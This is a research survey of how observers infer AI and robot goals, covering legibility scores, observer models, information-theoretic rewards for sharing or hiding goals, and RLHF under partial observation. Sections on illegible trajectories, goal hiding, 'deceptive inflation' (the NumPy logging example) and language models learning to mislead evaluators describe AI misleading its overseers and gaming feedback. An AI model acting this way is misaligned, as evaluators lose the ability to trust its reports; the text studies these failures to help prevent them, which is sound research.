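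A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' actions far better, but the pedagogic robot was no more accurate when it used this model. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of two possible rewards and nine demonstrations. One model makes the demonstrations four times as likely as the other does, but gives the correct rewards a lower probability (1/8 compared with 4/27). The paper prints a smaller figure than 4/27, which would contradict the claim, but this looks like an error in an exponent. Designers choosing an observer model should therefore check how well it predicts both people's actions and their conclusions.

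### What people infer from a robot that is learning

Most of the observer models described so far assume that the agent already knows how to do its task. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied people watching agents that were still learning their tasks.

In an exploratory study, nine people watched videos of a reinforcement-learning agent crossing a frozen lake on a grid. They imagined being its teacher, though they could not intervene, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers identified four themes in the 264 statements: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

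The researchers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it in human terms. For a preregistered follow-up with 34 people recruited online, they replaced the elf in the videos with two robots that used different learning algorithms. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table. Each participant saw an early, a middle and a late stage of both robots' training and answered questions about each theme, which produced 816 responses. Hilpert and colleagues divided the answers into four groups per theme.

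| Theme | What people attributed to the robot |
|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task, doing it well, learning about the environment, or no goal |
| Knowledge | What the task requires, how to do it, what the environment is like, or no knowledge |
| Decision making | Trying things at random, using experience, aiming for an expected outcome, or no decisions |
| Learning | Exploring, responding to feedback, reasoning, or no learning |

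People's estimates of the robots' progress broadly followed the real learning curves. Their explanations also changed as training went on, and by the last videos they had almost stopped saying that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings.

A fixed list of task goals leaves out many of the explanations people give for a robot's behaviour. If a person thinks a robot is exploring, she may interpret a detour as an experiment, even if the robot is changing its path to reveal its goal. Some participants thought the medication robot wanted to be safe, although its reward depended on distance and on delivering the box.

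The study doesn't show how common such interpretations would be if nobody asked about them. The questionnaire named each theme, and its introduction explained reinforcement learning and the robots' rewards. One researcher did the main coding, and Hilpert and colleagues did not test whether independent coders would agree. Participants did not assign probabilities to possible goals, so the results can suggest what an observer model should include but not what probabilities it should use.

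### Living with an imperfect model

An agent that is unsure about its observer can keep several observer models and choose the behaviour that works best on average across them, or plan for the worst observer it considers plausible. The grid shows how these approaches differ. Suppose the person either watches from the start or looks up after two moves and assumes the agent started from where she first sees it. The table gives the average probability of A over five moves, counting 0.5 for each move she misses. All three routes are equally short.

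| Route to A | Watches from the start | Looks up after two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left, up, up, up | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Left, up, left, up, up | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Up, up, left, left, up | 0.77 | 0.77 |

An agent that is sure its observer is attentive should take the first route. If both observers are equally likely, the second has the best average score, at 0.85. An agent that plans for the worst case would choose the third, because its lowest score is 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the second. The third route is slightly clearer to the inattentive observer than the second, but much less clear to the attentive one. Planning for the worst case can therefore sacrifice a lot of clarity, and its result depends entirely on which observers the designer considers plausible.

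The work described here contains little evidence that either approach helps real observers. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour, which allows for more than one kind of person, but it did not make the robot's inferences more accurate. For explicable plans, Chakraborti and colleagues mention a pessimistic observer who is satisfied only if every possible way of completing the plan makes sense. This definition is stricter, but it may not make the resulting plans easier for people to understand.

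Fitting the model to individuals may not help, even when people differ widely. Milli and Dragan estimated how pedagogic each person in the teaching group was, and found that the values varied widely and tended to cluster in two groups. But they report that having the robot estimate this for each person made no difference to its performance. Hong and colleagues' inferences improved as their model came closer to human behaviour, though they used combined data from ten people. *Supervised Reward Inference* learns the relation between rewards and behaviour from examples instead of assuming a formula. The examples have to come from the same distribution as the behaviour the system will later interpret, so a system trained on experts may misinterpret beginners.

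Testing with people has a better record, partly because it can reveal errors that nobody thought to include in a model. Dragan and Srinivasa found in such tests that too much exaggeration confuses viewers, and Huang and colleagues changed how their method chose examples because of their test results. Tests can also show that a crude model is good enough. Faria and colleagues, for example, made a robot's goal clearer to people by planning for an observer without memory.

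## Why optimising an observer's beliefs can mislead

An agent with an accurate observer model can predict what a person will conclude from each action it might take. The agent's objective determines which conclusion it aims for. A model that helps a robot make its goal clear can therefore also help it leave people unsure or give them a false impression, and a more accurate model makes the robot better at all three.

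### One score for informing and misleading

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, study a robot that has to be clear to some observers and unclear to others. They keep the legibility score used for reaching movements and add an illegibility score, which replaces the probability of the true goal G* with its complement:

Illegibility = ∫ [1 − P(G* | path up to t)] (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

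A path's legibility and illegibility scores always add up to 1. In the earlier example, the bent reach had a legibility of 0.77 and the straight one 0.65, so their illegibility scores are 0.23 and 0.35. A planner can search for legible or illegible paths with the same observer model and list of goals. In the information regularisation of Strouse and colleagues, too, the sign of one term determines whether the agent shares or hides its goal.

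Yammanuru and colleagues give each observer a motive between −1 and 1. The planner adds up legibility for observers with positive motives and illegibility for those with negative ones, weighting each by the size of the observer's motive. If two observers with motives of 1 and −1 see the same movements, the total is 1 whatever the robot does. The robot can be legible to one and illegible to the other only if they see different parts of its path.

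A low legibility score can mean that the observer is uncertain or that she is wrong. With four possible goals, a probability of 0.25 for the true one might come from an observer who considers all four equally likely, or from one who is 75% sure of a single wrong goal. Someone worried about deception would need to look at the probabilities of all four goals.

### True goals and approval

The legibility score depends on P(G*), the probability the observer assigns to the agent's true goal. If she becomes convinced of a different goal, P(G*) falls and the agent loses reward, so it has no direct reason to mislead her about where it is going.

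An agent can still benefit indirectly when the observer has a false belief about something else. In the mazes of Lepers and colleagues, for example, the observer could predict one agent's actions only because it was wrong about the agent's location.

Other objectives reward the agent for the observer's opinion of its work. The agent then gets the same reward whether the observer's belief that it succeeded is true or false. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

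This kind of objective is common because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models. In its basic form, people compare two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains to score highly on it. The reward model is a kind of observer model, since it predicts how much people will approve of what they see.

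### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of the agent's behaviour, such as a log file. The evaluator assigns a probability to each behaviour that might have produced the log, then calculates the expected return, called the apparent return. She chooses between two logs by the Boltzmann formula, using apparent returns instead of true ones.

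Ordinary RLHF assumes that the human evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the return as it appears to the evaluator, up to a constant. More data of the same kind would only make the system better at predicting what looks good to her.

For any run, the apparent return equals the true return plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate. Lang and colleagues use the average sizes of these errors to define two failures, in which they compare the agent's policy with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

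- *Deceptive inflation*: the evaluator overestimates the agent more than she would under the reference policy, and the agent's apparent return is higher.
- *Overjustification*: the evaluator underestimates the agent less than she would under the reference policy, but the agent's true return is lower.

Overjustification can involve giving the evaluator accurate information but sacrificing too much to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

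They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is. The preferred policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so its apparent return minus its true return must be larger than the optimal policy's. This is possible only if the observer overestimates returns more or underestimates them less under the preferred policy.

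### A worked example

In one example, an assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 5 and failure −1. Default logging shows only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. Detailed logging also shows successes, but it reduces the value of a success by 1 because the evaluator dislikes long logs.

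The result depends on what the evaluator thinks when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The table compares a trusting evaluator, who believes with probability 0.9 that the installation succeeded, with a suspicious one, who believes this with probability 0.1. It leaves out the reward for installing Python, which is the same in every case.

| Assistant's choice | True value | Apparent value, trusting evaluator | Apparent value, suspicious evaluator |
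|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best choice is to install NumPy with default logging. RLHF with the trusting evaluator instead teaches the assistant to stop, because she usually assumes that NumPy is there. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 4.5. It also meets the definition of overjustification, even though the assistant gives no extra information, because the evaluator no longer underestimates any successful installations.

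With the suspicious evaluator, the assistant uses detailed logging. She now judges its work correctly, so the only problem is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up 0.5 of true value to convince her.

The assistant switches between these two choices when the evaluator's belief is 0.3. Default logging doesn't look best at any level of trust, because at best it produces the same log as stopping, and half the time it produces an error message. The evaluator could avoid the problem if she knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, since she would then know that an assistant that always stops has never installed NumPy. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values agree on average under these conditions, but they consider the conditions unrealistic.

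### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the system knows what the evaluator believes, it can account for those beliefs when learning from her choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs. In the NumPy example, the corrected system chose default logging with both the trusting and the suspicious evaluator, whereas ordinary RLHF made the wrong choice both times.

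The researchers also tried two versions of a second installation task. The corrected system found the best policy in one but did no better than ordinary RLHF in the other. The researchers attribute the success to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not fully determine the reward in either version. They also gave the system the evaluator's exact beliefs, which a designer working with real people would not know.

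An evaluator's feedback can leave the reward undetermined even when her beliefs are known. Suppose two outcomes always produce the same log, and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. The system can then infer only the average of their values from her choices. If the average is 10, both outcomes might be worth 10, or one might be worth 30 and the other −10. A system that guesses wrongly could pursue the harmful outcome while fitting her feedback perfectly.

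In the NumPy example, the evaluator's other choices supply the missing information. We can infer from them what stopping after Python is worth, and then work out the value of a silent success from the average. When the feedback does determine the return in this way, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, though the constant of proportionality may be large.

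Assigning a probability to every possible sequence of events would be impractical for a complex task, and people are unlikely to think this way. Lang and Forré therefore describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, the properties of behaviour that matter to her. The true return is calculated by multiplying each feature's actual strength by how much she values it and adding up the results. Her feedback is calculated the same way, but using the strengths she *believes* are present.

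Suppose an evaluator reviewing computer code gives one valid program a score of 2 and another, in which she notices a security vulnerability, a score of −3. The difference shows that a vulnerability lowers her score by 5. She then gives a third valid program a 2 because she misses its vulnerability. A system that knows about the vulnerability, and knows that she missed it, can correct the score to −3.

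If the evaluator never noticed a vulnerability in any of the code, her feedback would fit liking vulnerabilities as well as disliking them. The system can learn from an evaluator who makes mistakes if she sometimes recognises each kind of problem. More precisely, Lang and Forré show that the return can be recovered if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features she believes she has seen in various observations.

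### The observer model returns

This correction needs a model of what the evaluator believes, so it faces the same difficulties as other methods that need an observer model. Lang and Forré show that the model only has to be flexible enough to represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the correct model could produce, even if it doesn't match the evaluator's actual beliefs. They call this *covering* the correct model. The feedback must also determine the return under the model used, and the added flexibility makes this condition harder to meet.

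They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model. Its internal activations would serve as the features, since earlier research has found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear combinations of activations. A second version of the AI model would represent what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré propose three ways to get it:

- Show the same AI model only what the evaluator sees.
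- Prompt or retrain the AI model to think like a human evaluator.
- Use an earlier, less capable version from the AI model's training.

The first is suitable only if the AI model can't learn more than the evaluator from the same observations. The other two have to reproduce the evaluator's blind spots, an assumption that Lang and Forré call the most precarious in their proposal. A prompt might change what the AI model writes without changing its internal activations, which can still indicate that a statement is false when the model's answer treats it as true. An earlier version of the model might be less capable than the current one but miss different things than a person would.

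The proposal has not been tested, and Lang and Forré suggest starting with synthetic evaluators whose beliefs are known. Where the model is used also matters, because a description of what people fail to notice can correct their feedback before the agent trains on it, but could also help an agent rewarded for their approval look better than it is.

### Human evaluators and a small verifier

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training language models on human feedback made their wrong answers more convincing. Evaluators with limited time or expertise judged answers to questions and programming tasks, and overestimated how well the models performed. Lang and colleagues see this as evidence that deceptive inflation occurs outside their own small examples.

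Kirchner and colleagues, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a language model against a small verifier program that judged its solutions. This made the solutions easier for people to check but somewhat less accurate, just as a robot gives up some performance when it bends its path to reveal its goal.

Replacing the human judge with a program does not by itself prevent deception, because a model could still earn approval by exploiting the program's mistakes. The incentive to do so is much weaker if the reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, judged independently of the program. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, for example, a designer can give no reward for a wrong answer, however convincing it is.

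For tasks without known solutions, Lang and colleagues mention combining easy evaluations based on partial observations with more demanding ones based on everything that happened. Suppose the evaluator in the NumPy example inspects the computer itself after a random share of runs, her beliefs about the remaining runs stay the same, and the assistant trains on the average score. The trusting evaluator then has to inspect more than 58% of runs before default logging scores best, and the suspicious one more than 78%. Occasional inspections would not be enough, although a heavy penalty for misleading logs could reduce the number needed.

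The two language-model experiments show that training a model for a limited judge can make its answers either more misleading or easier to check. Comparing them does not establish how much of the difference came from the reward or the judge. A direct test would train the same model on the same tasks with the same judge, with and without a separate reward for being correct. This reward is unavailable for tasks whose results nobody can verify, and it is still unknown whether a model of the evaluator's beliefs could replace it when the evaluators are real people.

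## Making goals visible without modelling the observer

A designer without a reliable observer model could try to manage without one. Strouse and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for how strongly its behaviour depends on its goal, which the agent can work out from its own policy and experience. The agent trains alone and maximises

expected task reward + λ × I

where I is the information that its behaviour carries about the goal. A positive weight λ encourages the agent to reveal its goal, and a negative one encourages it to hide the goal. (Strouse and colleagues write this weight as β, the letter already used for rationality.) The designer has to know whether the agent's future partner will be a friend or an opponent, but nothing else about the partner enters the calculation.

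### Mutual information between goal and behaviour

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a goal G with probabilities P(g), it is H(G) = −Σ P(g) log₂ P(g), which is 1 bit for two equally likely goals and 0 if the goal is certain. The mutual information between the goal and some observation X is the average amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

I(G; X) = H(G) − H(G | X)

With two equally likely goals, an observation that always identifies the goal carries 1 bit, and one unrelated to the goal carries none.

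Strouse and colleagues use two measures of how much an agent reveals about its goal. Action information, I(A; G | S), is how much an action reveals to someone who can already see the state, and state information, I(S; G), is how much the state reveals by itself. Action information is easier to optimise, but it assumes that the observer can see the actions, which is unrealistic if they are the torques in a robot's joints. State information only requires the observer to see the states, but the agent has to count how often it visits each state under each goal.

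Strouse and colleagues justify using information as a substitute for the partner's success by considering a partner who has to guess which of two goals is the real one. The more uncertain the partner is, the more likely the guess is to be wrong, so they treat reducing uncertainty as equivalent to reducing errors. This is true for any single belief but not always for averages. Behaviour that always leaves the partner 75% sure of the more likely goal carries 0.19 bits of information about the goal, and the partner guesses wrongly 25% of the time. Behaviour that makes the partner certain 45% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing carries 0.45 bits, but the partner guesses wrongly 27.5% of the time. Strouse and colleagues accept that the relationship becomes more complicated with more than two goals, or when timing matters.

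### The action term as a divergence between policies

Mutual information is symmetric, so the amount an action reveals about the goal equals the amount the goal reveals about the action. In a single state s, this is the uncertainty about the action when the goal is unknown, minus the average uncertainty when it is known:

H(A | s) − Σ P(g) H(A | s, g)

Let π_g(a | s) be the agent's policy for goal g. Someone who doesn't know the goal can only expect the average of these policies, which Strouse and colleagues call the base policy:

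π₀(a | s) = Σ P(g) π_g(a | s)

Writing out the entropies and collecting the logarithms gives

Σ P(g) Σ π_g(a | s) log [π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

where the inner sum runs over the actions. This inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy for goal g and the base policy. Averaging it over the goals and the states the agent visits gives the action term.

In the two-goal grid, suppose the agent always starts by going left for A and right for B. The base policy at the start is half left and half right, so the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. If the agent goes up for both goals, both policies equal the base policy and the divergence is zero. For the Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the divergence is 0.25 bits.

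The formula departs slightly from the definition of I(A; G | S), because the base policy weights each goal by its initial probability in every state, while the definition uses the goal's probability given the current state. If the agent reaches a certain square only when it wants A, being there already identifies the goal, so its next action adds no information. The formula can still give a full bit there if the agent's policy for B would choose a different action. It therefore gives an upper estimate of the action information, and an agent that has already made its goal clear keeps receiving the bonus.

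Repeated bonuses could encourage an agent to delay reaching its goal so that it can keep signalling. The weight in the first experiment was too small to have this effect. A fully revealing step added at most 0.025, whereas each step of delay reduced the value of the final reward of 1 by a fifth, because the discount factor was 0.8. Measuring the information in the whole trajectory would remove the incentive, since with two equally likely goals the total can't exceed 1 bit, however long the path is.

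### Training the agent alone

Training with the action term uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. Each episode goes as follows:

1. The environment draws a goal and a starting state.
2. The agent follows its current policy for that goal until the episode ends.
3. At each step, the algorithm calculates the divergence between the goal's policy and the base policy, and adds λ times this number to the task reward.
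4. The algorithm makes an action more likely if the total modified reward that followed it was higher than expected.
5. It also adjusts the action probabilities in each visited state directly, to increase the divergence if λ is positive or reduce it if λ is negative.
6. It updates its estimate of the reward to expect from each state.

The fourth step lets the agent plan ahead by learning to head for places where it can signal or hide later. Persiani and Hellström's adjustment to finished policies does not allow this.

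The state term works similarly, but the main part of its bonus is log [P(s | g) / P(s)], which compares how often the agent visits a state under the current goal with how often it does so overall. If a square accounts for 15% of the agent's steps when the goal is A and 5% when it is B, its overall share is 10%. With λ = 1, the bonus for being there is 0.58 when the goal is A and −1 when it is B. Another part of the update makes the agent visit the state less often under the other goals.

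The tests involved few states, five actions and two goals. Strouse and colleagues suggest handling continuous actions by approximating the base policy with a normal distribution, and continuous states by replacing the counts with estimates from a density model.

### Two experiments with artificial partners

In the first experiment, the two possible goals were the top corners of a 5 × 5 grid. The correct corner was worth 1 and the wrong one −1. An agent that had learned to share its goal generally went towards the correct side from its first move. An agent that had learned to hide its goal went up as far as it could before turning, which took no extra steps.

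Strouse and colleagues then stopped the agent's training and introduced a partner that could see its position and actions but not its goal. The partner used a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier inputs, and trained with the agent for 200,000 steps. They trained five agents of each kind and ten partners for each agent, and reported results from only the best partner for each agent.

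The partner took about 30% longer to reach the goal when the agent hid it than when the agent shared it. The agent also reached the goal first more often when it was hiding. Both information terms had these effects. With an agent trained only on the task reward, the partner performed somewhere in between, but closer to how it did with the sharing agent. Most of the 30% difference therefore came from hiding. An agent trained only on the task reward already revealed much of what the partner needed, although partners trained with sharing agents varied less in performance.

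Reporting only the best of ten partners probably understates the average difference, because partners varied most when the agent hid its goal, and picking the best raises the result more when partners vary more. The best partner's result is a reasonable estimate of what a capable opponent could achieve, but it doesn't show how an average partner would do with an agent that shares its goal.

The second experiment tested whether an agent would give up reward to hide its goal. Each of two doors needed its own key, and the agent could pick up only one key per episode. It could also take a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. The partner started closer to the doors, so it could win if it learned early which door was correct.

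An agent encouraged to hide its goal learned to fetch the master key in about half of its randomly initialised training runs. The partner then reached the door first or at the same time in much less than half of episodes. It did so in almost every episode against agents encouraged to share their goal or trained only on the task reward. Both kinds of agent took the shortest route, so encouraging the agent to share its goal made no visible difference in this game.

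These experiments give better evidence for hiding goals than for making agents easier to understand. They also involved no people. The partners were programs that had trained with the finished agent, and a person seeing a robot for the first time would not have had that practice.

### An observer who already knows the policy

The method has no separate observer model, but the divergence itself describes an observer. By Bayes' rule,

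π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s) = P(g | s, a) / P(g)

The right-hand side shows how much more probable goal g becomes when an observer sees action a in state s. To calculate this, the observer must know how likely each goal is before seeing the action, what the agent does in that state for each goal, and how to apply Bayes' rule. Like the explicit observer model of Persiani and Hellström, this observer starts each step with the original goal probabilities and ignores the agent's earlier actions.

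A real observer who doesn't know the policy may learn much less. The table gives four ways to choose the first move in the two-goal grid. The last column is for the Boltzmann observer with β = 1, who expects efficient routes but hasn't learned this agent's habits.

| First move for A | First move for B | Steps to the goal | Action information | Boltzmann observer's probability for the true goal |
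|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | 5 | 1 bit | 0.88 |
| Up | Right | 5 | 1 bit | 0.50 if it is A, 0.88 if it is B |
| Right | Left | 7 | 1 bit | 0.12 |
| Up | Up | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, "up" identifies goal A to anyone who knows the policy, because the agent never starts by going up for B. The Boltzmann observer learns nothing from this move, because it suits both goals equally well. The first two rows have the same length and the same action information, so neither the task reward nor the information term favours the one that an untrained observer would understand. Strouse and colleagues point out that the sharing agents in the first experiment could also sometimes go up, as long as they did so for only one of the two goals.

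The third row would mislead the Boltzmann observer. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this result. When goals are equally likely, exchanging which behaviour goes with which goal leaves the information between goal and trajectory unchanged. According to the paper, an AI model carried out its derivations, but this one is easy to check because the formula sums over all the goals and doesn't depend on their labels. In the paper's example, a person uses an interface to pursue one of two goals and succeeds 90% of the time. If the interface is rewired to deliver the other goal's outcome, the trajectory still carries 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

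Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider such an exchange harmless when the goal belongs to the agent, as in Strouse and colleagues' method. This is reasonable for a partner that learns the new code, but not for a person who has her own expectations. The task reward gives some protection against the misleading moves in the third row, because they add two steps to each trip, but none against the code in the second row, which does not reduce the reward.

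Strouse and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They describe their measures as upper bounds on what an observer can infer, and note that a partner with limited computing power may not be able to decode all the available information. The bound applies to one observation at a time, because an observer who remembers several actions can combine them to infer more.

An upper bound on what observers can infer from an agent's actions is more useful for hiding a goal than for sharing it. If the actions carry no information about the goal, nobody can infer it from them, however well they know the agent. But the person watching may fail to infer the goal even when the actions carry a full bit, which could let someone else infer it. Lepers and colleagues note that when an agent hides its goal using an explicit observer model, the modelled observer doesn't know that the agent may be trying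 to trick her, so the deception could fail once she suspects it.

With an explicit model of the observer, an agent can also communicate things other than its goal. In one extension that Lepers and colleagues discuss, the agent shows itself in particular places to tell the observer that there is an intruder and where the intruder is. The information terms that Strouse and colleagues use would not reward this, because those terms measure only what behaviour reveals about the goal.

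### What other methods assume

Other methods that use little or no explicit modelling of people make different assumptions about who is watching.

| Method | What earns the agent extra reward | What it assumes about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Action information | Acting differently for different goals | Knows the agent's policy for every goal |
| State information | Visiting different states for different goals | Knows how often each state occurs under each goal |
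| Learned discriminator | Reaching states from which a program can guess the goal | Notices what the program notices |
| Influence | Responding to a partner's recent moves | Reacts like the partner in training |
| Predictability | Moving in a regular way | Has seen enough earlier behaviour to learn the pattern |
| Human-like behaviour | Acting as a person with the same goal would | Expects the agent to act like a person |

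Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained a discriminator, a neural network that guesses what an agent is doing from the states it visits. The agent had no task reward. At the start of each episode, it received a random label z, and it had to develop a recognisably different skill for each label. Its reward in state s was

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct label, and p is the probability of drawing that label. With two equally likely labels, the reward is 0.57 when q is 0.88, zero when q is 0.5, and −1.43 when q is 0.12. The discriminator trains at the same time and gets better at recognising the skills. Simulated robots learned to run, jump and do backflips this way.

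Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator states rather than actions because an outside observer can't see every action. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup if the cup doesn't move. Their objective also discourages the agent from revealing the label through actions that don't change the state, whereas Strouse and colleagues' action term rewards informative actions even when they have no visible effect.

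The discriminator's average score is a lower bound on the information the states carry about the goal, because no guesser can do better on average than one who knows the exact probabilities. A high score shows that at least one observer, the discriminator, can infer the goal from the behaviour. Strouse and colleagues chose not to use a discriminator because it would imply a more specific model of the observer than they wanted. A specific model can be useful, though, because a designer could hide from the discriminator whatever a person wouldn't see, or train it on people's guesses.

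Without such limits, the agent and the discriminator can end up using signals that a person wouldn't understand. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable, even if the skills don't differ in any meaningful way. They therefore also reward the agent for acting as randomly as possible within each skill, which pushes the skills further apart. A person might notice these larger differences more easily, but still wouldn't know which label belonged to which skill.

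The guesses can also come from people's own behaviour. In *LIMIT* (2023), an interface has to convey hidden information θ, such as the location of a lost phone, to a person. The paper proposes maximising I(a; θ | s), where a is now the *person's* action. This has the same form as the action term of Strouse and colleagues, but a signal that people ignore would score zero, however informative it was in principle. Measuring it requires people to respond, which brings back the interaction that Strouse and colleagues wanted to avoid. A signal could also score well if people consistently went to the wrong place, because mutual information measures how well their actions predict θ, not whether those actions are correct.

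The choice of what to measure matters even when the observer model is explicit. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, Information Gain Legibility, that shapes the agent's reward using the change in the entropy of the observer's beliefs. With two possible goals, an observer who gives the true goal a probability of 0.12 has the same entropy as one who gives it 0.88, so entropy alone doesn't show whether the observer favours the true goal. Liu and colleagues' method instead measures how far the observer's beliefs are from the true goal.

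### Rewarding influence

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, reward an agent for responding to the other party. They use transfer entropy, which measures how much the other party's recent moves help to predict the agent's next action:

H(agent's action | agent's own history) − H(agent's action | both histories)

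Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes the agent more legible, because its responses become clearer. But their derivation shows only that legibility and transfer entropy both depend on how one party's movements relate to the other's. An agent that copied every sidestep its partner made could have high transfer entropy without revealing anything about its goal.

They tested the idea with a game in which two players approach each other along a corridor. Each player secretly wants either to meet the other or to pass, and on each turn moves forward and chooses left, straight or right. When both want the same outcome, they succeed or fail together. The table gives the success rates in these cases for pairs of agents that trained together for 30,000 episodes.

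| Pair | Success with a shared objective |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents | 63.5% |
| One ordinary, one rewarded for responding | 77.0% |
| Two rewarded for responding | 91.7% |
| Two penalised for responding | 49.7% |

Random play succeeds half the time. When the objectives conflicted, the responsive agent lost 63% of its games against an ordinary agent, so its openness put it at a disadvantage.

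Tests with unfamiliar partners show that greater responsiveness can't explain all of the improvement. With three partners that followed fixed rules, ordinary agents reached shared objectives 43–45% of the time and responsive agents 70–76%. But agents penalised for responding reached them 60–70% of the time, also far more often than ordinary agents.

Jiang and colleagues also had 26 people play 100 rounds on a screen against each kind of agent. When objectives matched, people's odds of success were about 25% higher with the responsive agent than with the resistant one (p = 0.022). No other comparison between two kinds of agent was significant, including responsive against ordinary (p = 0.62 when objectives matched). People's ratings of the agents didn't differ significantly either. Jiang and colleagues report that, with a physical robot, more influence improved people's results when objectives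 matched and worsened them when objectives conflicted. On the screen, the effect under conflicting objectives had tended in the opposite direction.

The method needs no explicit model of a person, but the agent still needs a training partner. Jiang and colleagues used an ordinary learning agent, in place of an observer model, to train the agents that people would face. They assumed this partner was the closest match to a typical human.

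### Rewarding predictable behaviour

Other researchers reward regular behaviour without considering goals. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a multiple of the entropy rate from the agent's reward. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states before it. An agent that always follows the same path has an entropy rate of zero.

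The entropy rate depends on the whole policy, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace it during training with a simpler quantity, the uncertainty about where each action will lead. They prove that at least one deterministic policy minimises this quantity, and that any deterministic policy that does so also minimises the true entropy rate. The agent estimates the uncertainty from the errors of its learned model of the environment.

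In a simulated highway, the most strongly regularised agent drove about 10% slower than an agent trained on the ordinary reward with the same kind of algorithm, and it stopped overtaking. Its episodes lasted about 21% longer, and it earned more reward in total but less per step. On a roundabout, the regularised agents drove at a constant high speed to get through as quickly as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity. Drivers waiting to enter might not find this easier to deal with.

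Jarne Ornia and colleagues call an agent predictable if standard inference algorithms can easily predict its next state from its past states. This suits an observer who has watched the agent for a long time, but a new observer has no past data. A low entropy rate also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. In the two-goal grid, every action has only one possible outcome, so the simplified measure is zero for all policies, whether the agent goes left at once or goes up three times first.

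*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) instead minimises uncertainty about the agent's sequence of actions, given a learned summary of the states. The agent trains the prediction model on its own experience, so the implied observer again knows the agent well. A person who sees the states differently might find the same actions hard to predict.

### Staying close to human behaviour

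Keeping the agent close to what people do is another way to avoid private codes. Strouse and colleagues discuss a related algorithm, published by Teh and others in 2017. It keeps an agent's policies for different goals close to a shared base policy, so that the agent can reuse what it learns for one goal when pursuing another. This corresponds to a negative λ in the notation above, so the algorithm tends to hide the agent's goal.

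To solve this, the designer would need to compare the agent with people pursuing the *same* goal. Replacing the shared policy with an average of human behaviour across all goals would not work, because an agent that matched the average exactly would act the same way for every goal. Suppose people heading for A in the grid go left first 80% of the time and up first 20% of the time. Always going left then differs from their behaviour by log₂(1 / 0.8), or 0.32 bits, and always going up differs by 2.32 bits. A penalty on this divergence would favour going left and discourage the code in which "up" means A.

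But if people heading for A usually went up first, the same penalty would teach the agent to conceal its goal for longer. People don't automatically make their goals clear. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, they took more revealing routes when asked to show a goal than when just trying to reach it. Recordings of people deliberately showing their goals might therefore be a better reference than recordings of ordinary behaviour.

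People may also expect a robot to move differently from a person, as the varied expectations of HERB's reach suggested. Gong and Zhang's method addresses this by learning what people expect of the agent from their comparisons, then penalising divergence from those expectations. A policy copied from human behaviour could remove the need to collect those comparisons, but using it to make a robot understandable would assume that observers expect the robot to act as a person would.
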